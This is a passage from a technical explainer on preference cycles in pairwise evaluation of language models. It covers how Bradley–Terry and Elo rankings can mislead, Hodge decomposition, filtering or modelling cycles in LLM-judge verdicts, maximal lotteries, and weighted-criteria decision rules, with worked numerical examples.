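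The mixture also does not explain all the violations that led Chawla and colleagues to propose it. Both Gemma models failed the test of one scale with equal noise on cities and half-lives, but the fitted mixture had only one component in each case. For Gemma 3 12B on half-lives, the median excess was 4.1 percentage points, larger than the 2.6 points for GPT-OSS 20B on moral dilemmas, where the fitted mixture had 3.9 components. Something other than several orderings must have caused at least some of these failures.

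The fit also uses only the number of wins for each pair, so Birnbaum's objection that choice rates alone can't show how a judge chose applies here. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the components lack independent validation and suggest examining the models' written reasoning or internal activity. One could also ask a model for several comparisons in a single session and check whether its choices follow the same component throughout, or name one of the proposed values in the prompt and check whether its choices then follow the matching ordering.

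## What does a one-dimensional ranking hide?

A Bradley–Terry fit produces scores for almost any table of comparisons, even one containing only a cycle. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) gives the condition for a unique set of finite scores, which is that in every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. A cycle through all the items meets this condition.

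If a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time, the fit gives all three items the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If a judge always picks A over both B and C, the fit fails because no finite score for A is high enough.

As in the likelihood-ratio test, the 60% cycle with equal counts gives three equal scores. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell this judge from one who finds the three items equally good.

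### How the schedule can decide the ranking

Suppose the judge has the same preferences, but the evaluator compares A with B and B with C 1,000 times each, and C with A only 100 times. A wins 600 times against B and 40 times against C, for a total of 640 wins. B wins 1,000 times in total, and C wins 460 times.

The best-fitting scores must reproduce these totals, and they are about 0.30 for A, 0 for B and −0.30 for C. These scores predict that A beats B 57.5% of the time and C 64.7% of the time, which gives A 575 + 65 = 640 wins. The fit therefore ranks the items A, B, C and overestimates A's win rate against C, which was only 40%.

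The loop rule explains the ranking. Score differences round the loop must sum to zero, but the observed log-odds sum to 1.22, so the fit has to change the log-odds of some pairs. It changes a pair with few comparisons more, because a bad prediction there worsens the overall fit less. The C–A pair has a tenth as many comparisons as each of the others, so the fit subtracts ten twelfths of the 1.22 from its log-odds and one twelfth from each of the other two. This leaves log-odds of about 0.405 − 0.101 = 0.304 for A over B and for B over C.

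The ranking becomes B, C, A if A–B is the pair with only 100 comparisons, and C, A, B if that pair is B–C. Changing the comparison schedule can therefore put any of the three items first, even though the judge's preferences stay the same.

The usual error bars don't show this, because they only measure how much a gap would vary if the evaluator repeated the same schedule and the Bradley–Terry model were true. In the first schedule, for example, the gap between A and B looks reliable because it is 0.30, five times its standard error of about 0.06.

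If the evaluator never compares C with A, the fit exactly reproduces both observed rates of 60% and predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. A leaderboard that compares every model only with one baseline, as AlpacaEval does, can never detect a cycle, because its comparisons contain no loops.

### Splitting a table into scores and cycles

An evaluator can measure how much of a table the scores leave out. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) do this with the combinatorial Hodge decomposition, which splits the table into score differences and a cyclic component.

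When every pair has equal weight, the calculation is short.

1. Add up each item's log-odds against the other items and divide by the total number of items. This gives the item's score.
2. For each pair, subtract the difference between the two scores from the observed log-odds. What remains is the cyclic component.
3. Square the entries in each part and add them up. The cyclic share is the cyclic component's sum of squares divided by the whole table's.

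Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. A's score is (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, B's is (−1 + 1)/3 = 0, and C's is (−0.5 − 1)/3 = −0.5.

| Pair | Observed log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sum of squares | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The judge's preferences are transitive (A over B, B over C and A over C), yet the cyclic share is 0.75/2.25, or one third. The scores put the items in the right order, but they make A against C the most one-sided pair, at 73%, when it is actually the closest, at 62%.

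The sums of squares add up because the two parts are orthogonal, so changing the scores can't reduce the cyclic component. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They compare scores to prices. Given a set of exchange rates between currencies, consistent prices exist only if a trader who goes round any loop of exchanges ends up with the original amount. The loop sum is the trader's profit or loss on a logarithmic scale.

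For three items with equal weights, the cyclic share equals the squared loop sum divided by three times the sum of the squared log-odds. In a majority cycle, all three log-odds round the loop have the same sign, so the squared loop sum exceeds the sum of squares and the share is more than one third. Without a cycle, the share is at most two thirds, which it reaches when A beats B and B beats C by equal log-odds while A and C tie. A share between one third and two thirds is therefore possible with or without a cycle.

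The cyclic share also depends on the weights. Jiang and colleagues allow weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. The 60% cycle has a cyclic share of 100% when every pair has the same number of comparisons, but 36% under the schedule with 1,000, 1,000 and 100 comparisons. An evaluator who reports a cyclic share should also report the weights.

### Where the inconsistency lies

Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic component into a part that shows up in loops of three and a part, which they call harmonic, that shows up only in longer loops. Suppose the evaluator compares only A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, and each beats the next 60% of the time. No three items have all been compared with one another, so a search for circular triads finds nothing, but the loop of four is still inconsistent. The harmonic part can't occur when the evaluator has compared every pair, because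 zero loop sums in all the triples then imply that scores fit the whole table.

A dataset can lack most ratings and still have data on almost every pair of items. In the Netflix data that Jiang and colleagues examined, more than 99% of possible ratings were missing, but fewer than 0.22% of film pairs had no viewer who had rated both. They therefore considered a harmonic component unlikely.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a ranking may still be reliable on a coarse scale if most of the inconsistency is in loops of three. In their example, food lovers may not agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them may prefer the second group to the first. The order of the 4th, 60th and 100th items would then be trustworthy, even though the ranks of the 27th, 28th and 29th might mean little. This also requires the loops to involve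 items with similar scores, which the evaluator can check.

### Equal counts don't remove the problem

When every pair is compared equally often, a fit to margins, such as points differences in sport, can recover the score part of the table, but a Bradley–Terry fit to wins and losses may not. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point this out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*.

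For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 85% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 145 times and B wins 139 times. Bradley–Terry ranks items by total wins when every pair is compared equally often, so it puts A first. Hodge scores rank items by average log-odds, and they put B first because its 99% win rate over C corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. Total wins measure how often an item would beat an opponent drawn at random from the others, while average log-odds give more weight to near-certain wins.

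### When attention varies

A fit can also rank items wrongly when every majority preference is correct. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the choices of a human judge who has limited time and attention:

log-odds of A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

An item's value is what the judge would assign it after considering everything relevant. The default covers influences such as presentation order or a familiar format. The attention multiplier determines how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. An even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice, such as a subtly misleading claim in a fluent paragraph. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

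If the judge pays equal attention to every pair and has no defaults, the log-odds are proportional to the differences in value and the fitted ranking is correct. When attention varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0. The judge can easily see why B is better than C, but would have to check references to see why A is better than either.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | How often the better item wins |
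|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% |

With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins about 120 times and B about 128 times, so the fit ranks B above A and predicts that A beats B only 47% of the time. The better item wins most comparisons in every pair, but B beats C so often that it overtakes A in the ranking.

Collecting more judgments doesn't correct this error. Xing proves that when all the win rates are close to 50%, the Bradley–Terry scores converge to the score part of the Hodge decomposition, with each pair weighted by how often it is sampled. The scores depend on the comparison schedule and on what the judge noticed, as well as on the items' values.

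People can differ greatly in attention or ability. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected the log-odds of some people's choices six times as much as others'. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times gave some, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. This was a perceptual task with known answers, so the figures may not apply to judgments of essays or chatbot responses. But recording how long human judges take could help an evaluator distinguish a close comparison from one the judge hardly examined.

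### A bias that fits perfectly

Uneven attention usually leaves a cyclic component that an evaluator can detect, but a uniform taste for some format does not. Suppose the three answers have values of 2, 1 and 0 as before, and the judge pays equal attention to every pair, with a multiplier of 1. But C has neat headings and bullet points, which add 3 to its appeal in every comparison. The log-odds are then 1 for C over A, 2 for C over B and 1 for A over B. Bradley–Terry scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C fit these log-odds exactly, so the cyclic component is zero even though the worst answer ranks first.

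The bias is invisible in the comparisons because it gives each answer a fixed bonus, just as a criterion with a fixed weight does. A bonus for headings looks the same as a bonus for accuracy. Xing proves more generally that, for any proposed set of values, some pattern of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. Collecting more choices of the same kind, or fitting a larger model to them, therefore can't show which values are right.

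A good fit therefore shows that one number per item can reproduce the judge's choices, but not that the number measures the intended quality. To check that, an evaluator needs information from outside the table, such as a fact-check of each answer or a test that changes only the formatting. The same result means that a cyclic component can't show that uneven attention caused it, as Xing proposes, because many combinations of values, attention and defaults produce the same probabilities.

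### The limits of Elo ratings

Elo ratings share these weaknesses. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, with a larger change when the result was less expected. If the players' strengths and the schedule stay the same, the ratings settle around the Bradley–Terry scores.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that Elo can misrank players even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C at a rate γ above 50%, and B beats C at a higher rate δ. If all pairs play equally often, A averages 2γ wins per round and B averages 1 − γ + δ, so B gets the higher rating whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. If γ is 55%, B is rated above A when B beats C more than 65% of the time. If γ is at least two thirds, no value of δ can put B ahead. The example with uneven attention is another case of this kind of misranking.

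Adding a near-copy of an existing item can also change the ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that someone could manipulate Elo ratings this way. Suppose the evaluator adds an exact copy of C to the 60% cycle and compares each pair of the four items 100 times.

| Item | Wins before adding the copy, out of 200 | Wins after adding the copy, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
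| A | 100 | 140 |
| B | 100 | 160 |
| C | 100 | 150 |
| Copy of C | – | 150 |

B moves from a tie to first place because it now usually beats two opponents, and A drops to last because two opponents now usually beat it. A developer who enters several similar versions of a model on a leaderboard could accidentally cause such a change. If the preferences followed Bradley–Terry exactly, adding a copy would not change the gaps between the other items.

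*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging, a way of averaging results that redundant players and tasks don't affect. Under this method, human performance tied with the best AI agents in the paper's data, which suggested that agents had not yet surpassed people. The weighting of opponents and tasks can therefore change an evaluation's main conclusion.

How much this matters for real games is less clear. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites evidence of intransitivity in human chess, the game for which Elo designed his system. But Bertrand and colleagues recovered a fully transitive ordering from online games between strong chess players, using only pairs with more than 80 games. StarCraft II, a video game, was less transitive. Their method looks at the largest pattern in the results, so it could miss smaller cycles in a game it classifies as transitive.

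### The case for a single ranking

A ranking can be useful even if it doesn't fully describe the judge's preferences. When every pair is compared the same number of times, an item's position reflects its average win rate against the others on the list, which is meaningful even if the preferences contain cycles. That may be all someone needs to choose a model that does well against a typical competitor.

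The cyclic component can also be too small to affect predictions much. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model had an average cyclic share of 2.5% from chance alone. Only about 0.8% of the simulations reached the observed share, so a single score per language model does not fully explain the votes.

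Using a one-dimensional ranking anyway lost very little information. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise. For two evenly matched models, the corrected figure corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate. No loop of three stood out once Xing allowed for the number of loops examined. The evidence for a cyclic component also weakened when ties counted as half a win for each model.

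These votes came from many people and prompts, so the cyclic component may come from pooling them, and the models in the dataset are old. The result still supports the defence, because a one-dimensional ranking predicted the votes almost as well as any description could, even though a test rejected Bradley–Terry at the 1% level.

Elo's predictions get worse as the cyclic component of a game grows. Bertrand and colleagues built artificial games by mixing the log-odds of a pure Elo game with those of a purely cyclic one, then predicted results for pairs they had left out of the fit. Elo's typical error was almost zero for the pure Elo game, about 10 percentage points when the cyclic game made up a quarter of the mixture, about 19 points when it made up half, and about 28 points for the purely cyclic game.

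However, a small cyclic share doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right where it matters. Suppose ten items include three leaders that form the 60% cycle. Each leader beats each of the other seven items 90% of the time, and those seven are equally good. The 21 comparisons between leaders and the rest have such large log-odds that the cyclic share is only about 0.5%. The scores predict most results very well, but none of the three leaders is the best. The ranking is therefore excellent for removing weak candidates, but it can't justify giving a single prize to one of the leaders, and an uneven schedule of comparisons could decide which one wins.

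### What to publish with a ranking

Readers can judge whether a ranking suits their purpose if the evaluator publishes four things with it.

- **The pair table:** how often each item beat each other item, with ties and the two orders of presentation recorded separately.
- **The counts:** how many times the judge compared each pair, including the pairs that the judge never compared.
- **The residuals:** the difference between the observed and predicted win rate for each pair.
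- **The cyclic share:** the value itself, the weights used to calculate it, and the share that noise alone would produce.

For the cycle with the uneven schedule, the first three fit in a small table.

| Pair | Comparisons | Observed rate | Predicted rate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1,000 | 60% | 57.5% | +2.5 points |
| B over C | 1,000 | 60% | 57.5% | +2.5 points |
| A over C | 100 | 40% | 64.7% | −24.7 points |

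The residual in the last row is about five times as large as chance would usually produce, since the standard error of the observed rate is about 5 points with 100 comparisons. The overall fit can look acceptable even when the prediction for one pair is very bad, especially if that pair has few comparisons.

Interpreting a cyclic share requires knowing the share expected from noise, because chance errors look mostly cyclic in a large table. With 30 items, if random errors are equally large for all 435 pairs, the scores absorb so little of the error that about 93% of its squared size goes into the cyclic component. A judge with a single scale can therefore produce a large cyclic share if the items are close in quality and each pair has few votes. Simulating votes from the fitted model, as Xing did, gives the right baseline for a particular schedule of comparisons.

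An evaluator can also publish a ranking that makes fewer claims. Okahara and colleagues suggest two summaries that remain meaningful when preferences contain cycles. A blockwise ranking sorts items into ordered groups, only as finely as the evidence allows. A dominance graph has an arrow from one item to another only when good evidence shows that the first beats the second. In the example with ten items, the blockwise ranking would put the three leaders in one group above the other seven. Given enough comparisons, the dominance graph would also show the cycle among the leaders.

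## What should an evaluator do when cycles appear?

An evaluator who finds a cycle can collect more judgments, delete some of them, fit a richer model or change the question. Each response relies on an assumption about what caused the cycle and will create problems if that assumption is wrong.

| Assumed cause | Response | Cost if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around one ranking | Average more judgments, or delete verdicts until no cycle is left | Averaging costs only time, but deletion can discard real preferences |
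| Stable cyclic preferences | Fit a model with a cyclic part, or choose by lottery | The model fits noise, and the lottery can pass over the best item |
| A trade-off that nobody fixed | Score each criterion separately and declare weights | The extra work may not address the real cause |

### If the cycles are noise

Collecting more judgments per pair is the safest start, because it helps whether or not the cycle is real. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) consider a simple judge who gives the usual answer with the same probability on every pair. They prove that after enough passes, the majority verdicts match the judge's underlying preferences on every pair, even if those preferences contain a cycle. For 20 items, their formula gives about 290 judgments per pair if the judge gives the usual answer 60% of the time, and about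 70 if that rises to 70%. These figures are rough because the result strictly holds only as the number of items grows very large.

An evaluator can also spread the judgments over several judges. Plain averaging counts every judge equally, so Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, give each judge a noise level σ:

log-odds that the judge picks A over B = (score of A − score of B) / σ.

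A judge with a large σ has little influence on the scores. The method estimates the scores and noise levels together, without human labels. Qian and colleagues report that it outperformed plain averaging on standard collections of machine-written text, and that the estimated noise levels closely tracked how often each judge produced cycles. But the model gives each item one score that all the judges share. If one judge consistently puts brevity before accuracy and the others do the opposite, the method treats that difference in priorities as noise and gives that judge a large σ too.

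### Deleting verdicts

*Voting with the Graph* describes Topological Consensus Rewards, a method that turns an LLM judge's comparisons into rewards for training another language model. The method deletes verdicts instead of collecting more.

1. The judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt. Each verdict becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie produces no arrow.
2. The method puts the answers in order. An answer that loses to none of the remaining answers goes to the front, and one that beats none of them goes to the back. If there is no such answer, the one with the most wins minus losses goes next at the front. The method repeats this until it has placed every answer.
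3. It deletes every arrow that points from a later answer to an earlier one.
4. Each answer's score is its wins minus its losses among the arrows that remain. The training procedure then rescales the scores within the group.

In the earlier example with five answers, the judge followed the order A, B, C, D, E but picked E over A. Every answer has at least one win and one loss, so the method picks the answer with the highest wins minus losses, and A and B tie at 3 − 1 = 2. If it places A first, the rest follow in order and it deletes only E over A, which leaves scores of 3, 2, 0, −2 and −3. If it places B first and A next, it deletes both A over B and E over A, and ranks B above A. The method uses this shortcut because finding the smallest possible set of deletions is slow for large graphs, but the shortcut can delete more than necessary.

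A three-item cycle shows how a wrong assumption can distort training. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, every answer has one win and one loss, so the tie-break alone decides which comes first. If the tie-break puts A first, the method deletes the preference for C over A and gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and −1. Training then favours A over C, although the judge preferred C. Counting wins would have given all three the same reward.

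*Voting with the Graph* tested several ways of turning verdicts into rewards by training Qwen3-14B with each and evaluating the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Source of the rewards | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 |
| Win rates, with cycles left in | 51.6 |
| Random deletion | 51.6 |
| Scores from the Hodge decomposition | 52.5 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 |

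Each score is an average over five runs, which typically varied by about one point. The 0.4-point lead over the Hodge scores could easily be chance, and the 1.3-point lead over win rates is about twice its standard error.

In the paper's simulations, 85% of the deleted verdicts were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulated judge had a true ranking and made random errors, so only errors could cause cycles.

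A low cycle count isn't a good target on its own. In the paper's comparison of four prompts with the same judge, the prompt that produced the fewest cycles (in 2.3% of sets of four answers) was also the least accurate, at 76.8%, while the one that produced the most (6.7%) was the most accurate, at 85.7%. The paper's explanation is that cautious prompts produce more ties, which leave fewer verdicts to form cycles.

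In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) delete inconsistent verdicts from the training data for LLM judges. They collected verdicts from a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, on answers from 14 other models. When answers formed a loop, they reranked those answers by number of wins and dropped the verdicts that contradicted the new order. This kept about 80% of the data. With the filtered data, the share of answers involved in an inconsistency, including inconsistent ties, fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. Agreement with human evaluators improved by only 0.6%, so accuracy improved much less than consistency.

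An evaluator can also combine several judges' verdicts into one graph before deleting arrows. This averages out errors that the judges don't share. But as the Condorcet paradox shows, combining verdicts can create a cycle that isn't in any single judge's verdicts, and deleting arrows then hides a disagreement between the judges.

### Filtering out whole tables

Huang and colleagues discard whole tables of comparisons that contain many cycles. They took 80 questions in eight categories, had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each, and compared 20 language models on all five versions, which gave a table of 190 pairs for each version. In each category they kept the 25 of 50 tables with the fewest cycles of three or four models, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to samples of these. With GPT-5 as the judge, the average rank correlation with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was about 0.89 with this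 filter and 0.86 without it.

Nearly all of this gain came from two categories, extraction and writing. It disappeared when Huang and colleagues kept at most two versions of each question, although about half of the gain remained with a smaller judge. The filter therefore seems to work partly by dropping whole questions. Noise produces the most cycles when answers are close in quality, so the models often differ clearly on questions with few cycles. Keeping only such questions may make the ranking more stable, but it also changes what the ranking measures.

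Better agreement with a leaderboard can't show that the deleted cycles were errors, because a leaderboard is a single ranking and can't contain a cycle. Suppose a judge really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the leaderboard ranks them A, B, C. Deleting the verdict for C over A improves the match, even though the judge would give that verdict again. Huang and colleagues say that cycle filtering improves internal reliability but doesn't guarantee validity.

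A more direct test is to repeat the deleted comparisons with new wordings and in both orders. Most of the deleted verdicts should reverse if they were random errors, and stay the same if they were real preferences.

### If the cycles are structure

If a cycle survives repetition, the evaluator can model it instead of deleting it. Okahara and colleagues add two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of A over B = score of A − score of B + cyclic term + effect of known features of the pair.

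The cyclic terms represent the part of the table that the Hodge decomposition separates from the scores. They add one free parameter for three items, 36 for ten and 406 for thirty, so they could easily fit noise. To limit this, the model assumes in advance that most cyclic terms are close to zero and allows large ones only where the data strongly support them. The fitted model also gives the probability that the choice rates satisfy weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity.

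The last term lets an evaluator test an explanation for the cycle. Suppose the evaluator suspects that the judge prefers the shorter answer whenever two answers are about equally accurate. The feature could be 1 if their accuracy is close and A is shorter, −1 if their accuracy is close and B is shorter, and 0 otherwise. If adding this feature shrinks the remaining cyclic terms to near zero, the data support the explanation. The difference in length alone couldn't explain a cycle, because length differences sum to zero around any loop, as score differences do. Okahara and colleagues tried the model on simulated data and on two datasets of dominance contests between animals, so it still needs testing on LLM judges.

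Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace a reward model's single score with several numbers. In the simplest version of their General Preference Model, each response has two numbers, and

log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If the second number is 1 for every response, this reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response's two numbers can also be read as the coordinates of an arrow. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each response beats the next equally often. Arrows of length 0.68 reproduce the 60% cycle.

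With enough numbers per response, the model can reproduce any finite table of log-odds. Zhang and colleagues report that it predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing. The model also processes each response only once, whereas a model that reads two responses together must process every pair. But this flexibility means it can also fit cycles due to chance or bias, and even a perfect fit leaves the evaluator with no obvious choice among the responses in a cycle.

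### Choosing one item from a cycle

In rock-paper-scissors, every option loses to another, but a player who picks each one a third of the time does as well as any opponent on average. Social choice theorists call such a mix a maximal lottery. It assigns each item a probability so that no rival beats the mix more than half the time, and at least one always exists.

The probabilities are unequal when some wins are larger than others. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%, so the margins over 50% are 40, 10 and 20 points. In a three-item cycle, each item's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 10 to 20 to 40, or 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Against A, the mix uses B 2/7 of the time and loses by 40 points, and uses C 4/7 of the time and wins by 20 points, so the average margin is zero.

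If one item beats every other, the lottery always picks it. Adding an exact copy of C splits C's share between the two copies and leaves the other shares unchanged, whereas adding a copy can change an Elo ranking.

However, the lottery can be very sensitive to small errors in the win rates. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. If A beats C 51% of the time, the lottery always picks A. If A beats C only 49% of the time, the lottery picks A 48% of the time, C 48% and B 5%. An evaluator would need thousands of judgments to tell 51% from 49%. Always picking A would do little harm here, since A loses only to C and still wins 49% of those comparisons.

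Nash learning applies the same idea to training language models. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a game between two models, where the goal is to find the model with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. The ideal solution wins at least half the time against any rival. A lottery suits this setting because a language model already produces different answers with different probabilities. A lottery is harder to defend for a single decision, such as awarding a prize, because a loser can point out that the judge preferred them to the winner.

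A maximal lottery can do badly on a criterion that matters. For example, the three answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; C, A, B on completeness; and B, C, A on brevity. If each pairwise verdict goes to the answer that wins on most criteria, the lottery picks each answer a third of the time. But against A, the lottery wins on accuracy only one time in six, counting A against itself as half a win.

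An evaluator can avoid combining the criteria into one verdict by choosing a Blackwell winner. The evaluator sets targets for the win rates on the separate criteria, then chooses the mix that comes closest to those targets against its hardest opponent. For example, the evaluator could set targets of 50% on accuracy and 25% on completeness, with none for brevity, and measure closeness by the largest shortfall.

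No mix of the three answers meets both targets. The best mix picks A 75% of the time and C 25%. Its lowest win rates are 37.5% on accuracy (against A) and 12.5% on completeness (against C), so it misses each target by 12.5 points. Increasing A's share would improve accuracy but hurt completeness. The targets set the trade-off between the two criteria, so the evaluator has to justify them as they would justify weights.

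### If the trade-off is missing

When the rubric has no trade-off rule, the most direct remedy is to add one. The judge scores each criterion separately, the person responsible for the decision sets the weights, and a program uses those weights to combine the scores.

Putting weights in the judge's prompt may not be enough. The main prompt in *Voting with the Graph* listed five criteria with weights from 30% down to 10% but asked only for a final verdict, so nobody could check whether the judge had applied the weights. This prompt produced the most cycles of any prompt, though that may be partly because it also discouraged ties.

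People often can't name exact weights, so Pan and colleagues let them specify a range. Their identified-first rule declares a winner only if that answer wins under every set of weights in the range. A program finds each answer's smallest and largest possible lead, and the rule returns "undetermined" unless both have the same sign.

The earlier answers A, B and C have scores for accuracy, completeness and brevity of (3,2,1), (2,1,3) and (1,3,2). Suppose the person responsible requires a weight of at least 0.4 for accuracy and at most 0.3 for brevity, with the three weights adding up to 1.

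| Pair | Lead of the first answer | Smallest lead | Largest lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 − 3 × brevity weight | 0.1 | 1 | A |
| A and C | 3 × accuracy weight − 1 | 0.2 | 2 | A |
| B and C | 1 − 3 × completeness weight | −0.8 | 1 | Undetermined |

A beats both B and C, so the evaluator can choose it without deciding between the other two. To get a full ranking, the evaluator would have to narrow the range of weights further, which can add verdicts but not reverse existing ones, and record the added assumption.

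These verdicts can't form a cycle if each answer has fixed scores, because the totals under any single admissible weighting can't.

The guarantee fails if the evaluator records only which answer wins on each criterion. Suppose four criteria rank four answers ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, and each criterion's weight can range from 0.2 to 0.4. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each on three of the four criteria. Any three criteria together outweigh the fourth, so the rule produces a cycle of all four answers.

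### Results on human judgments

Pan and colleagues tested the rule on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people judged four criteria and chose an overall winner. The table covers 30,425 comparisons. Disagreement means the rule and the person picked different winners, excluding cases where the person declared a tie.

| Rule | Comparisons decided | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One option is better on some criterion and worse on none | 78.0% | 0.9% |
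| Same, plus verdicts on which all weights from 0.20 to 0.40 agree | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Equal weights, so the winner of more criteria wins | 87.8% | 1.9% |

Allowing weights from 0.20 to 0.40 added 756 verdicts. The person had picked a winner in 723 of these cases, and the rule's verdict differed from theirs in 28 (3.9%). Mismatches were more common when trust, ethics and safety was the only criterion against the rule's verdict (14 of 225, or 6.2%) than when the only one against it was another criterion (14 of 498, or 2.8%). These counts are small, but they suggest that some people gave safety more weight than the range allowed.

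Comparisons that the range of weights leaves undecided are good candidates for human review. They accounted for 2,222 of the 26,710 verdicts under equal weights (8.3%), but 54% of the disagreements.

The low disagreement rates depend on using the same person's judgments throughout. In MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judge each pair of chatbot responses, Pan and colleagues applied a rule that picks a response only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When the rule used a person's own criterion judgments, its pick differed from that person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When it used the average judgments of the other three people, its pick differed in 780 cases (28.8%). The increase was similar when the judgments came from a single other person, so averaging wasn't the cause.

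People may also adjust their criterion judgments to fit their overall choice, which would make the 0.6% look better than it should. In either case, a clear trade-off rule can't determine whose criterion judgments to use. An LLM judge's criterion scores may differ from a user's in the same way.

Pan and colleagues also tried to infer each person's weights from up to four of their earlier choices on conflicting criteria. For two of the 80 people, no fixed weights fitted even these few choices. For the others, the inferred weights added 110 verdicts. The person had picked a winner in 106 of these cases, and the verdict differed from their choice in 16 of them (15%). Asking people for a range of weights and checking the resulting verdicts is therefore safer than inferring weights from a handful of choices.

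### From the first cycle to a decision

Suppose an editor has to publish one of three drafts of a help page, A, B and C. In a first pass, an LLM judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The evaluator then collects new judgments using 100 wordings of the question, each with the drafts shown in both orders. The invented counts below show how often the first-named draft in each pair won. The last three columns come from separate prompts that each name one criterion.

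| Pair | Shown first (of 100) | Shown second (of 100) | Overall (of 200) | Accuracy (of 200) | Completeness (of 200) | Brevity (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 72 | 58 | 130 | 170 | 160 | 20 |
| B over C | 70 | 56 | 126 | 165 | 25 | 150 |
| C over A | 74 | 60 | 134 | 15 | 155 | 170 |

1. **Check whether the cycle survives new judgments.** Each draft still beats the next more than half the time. The weakest result is 126 out of 200, which a fair coin would match or exceed less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the cycle had disappeared, the evaluator could have ranked the drafts by their average win rates and treated close ones as tied.
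2. **Compare the two orders.** Each draft does about 14 points better when shown first, so there is position bias. But the cycle runs in the same direction in both orders, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.
3. **Separate the judges.** Only one judge took part, so this isn't a Condorcet cycle.
4. **Look at one criterion at a time.** The drafts rank A, B, C on accuracy; C, A, B on completeness; and B, C, A on brevity. None of these rankings contains a cycle, so the cycle probably arises when the judge combines the criteria. The three overall rates add up to 1.95, so the judge could also be picking a criterion at random for each comparison. The remedy is the same in both cases.
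5. **Set the weights before calculating the winner.** Otherwise the editor could choose weights that favour a particular draft. Suppose the editor requires a weight of at least 0.4 for accuracy and at most 0.3 for brevity, and the drafts have the same scores as the three answers above. A then beats both rivals under every admissible weighting, and the editor publishes A. This overrules the judge's preference for C over A, so the evaluator should record the weights with the decision.
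6. **If nobody will set weights, report the result as undetermined.** If the editor still has to publish something, a maximal lottery based on the overall counts would pick A 29% of the time, B 38% and C 33%. A Bradley–Terry ranking would have put C first, with 208 wins against 196 each for A and B, and given no sign of the cycle.
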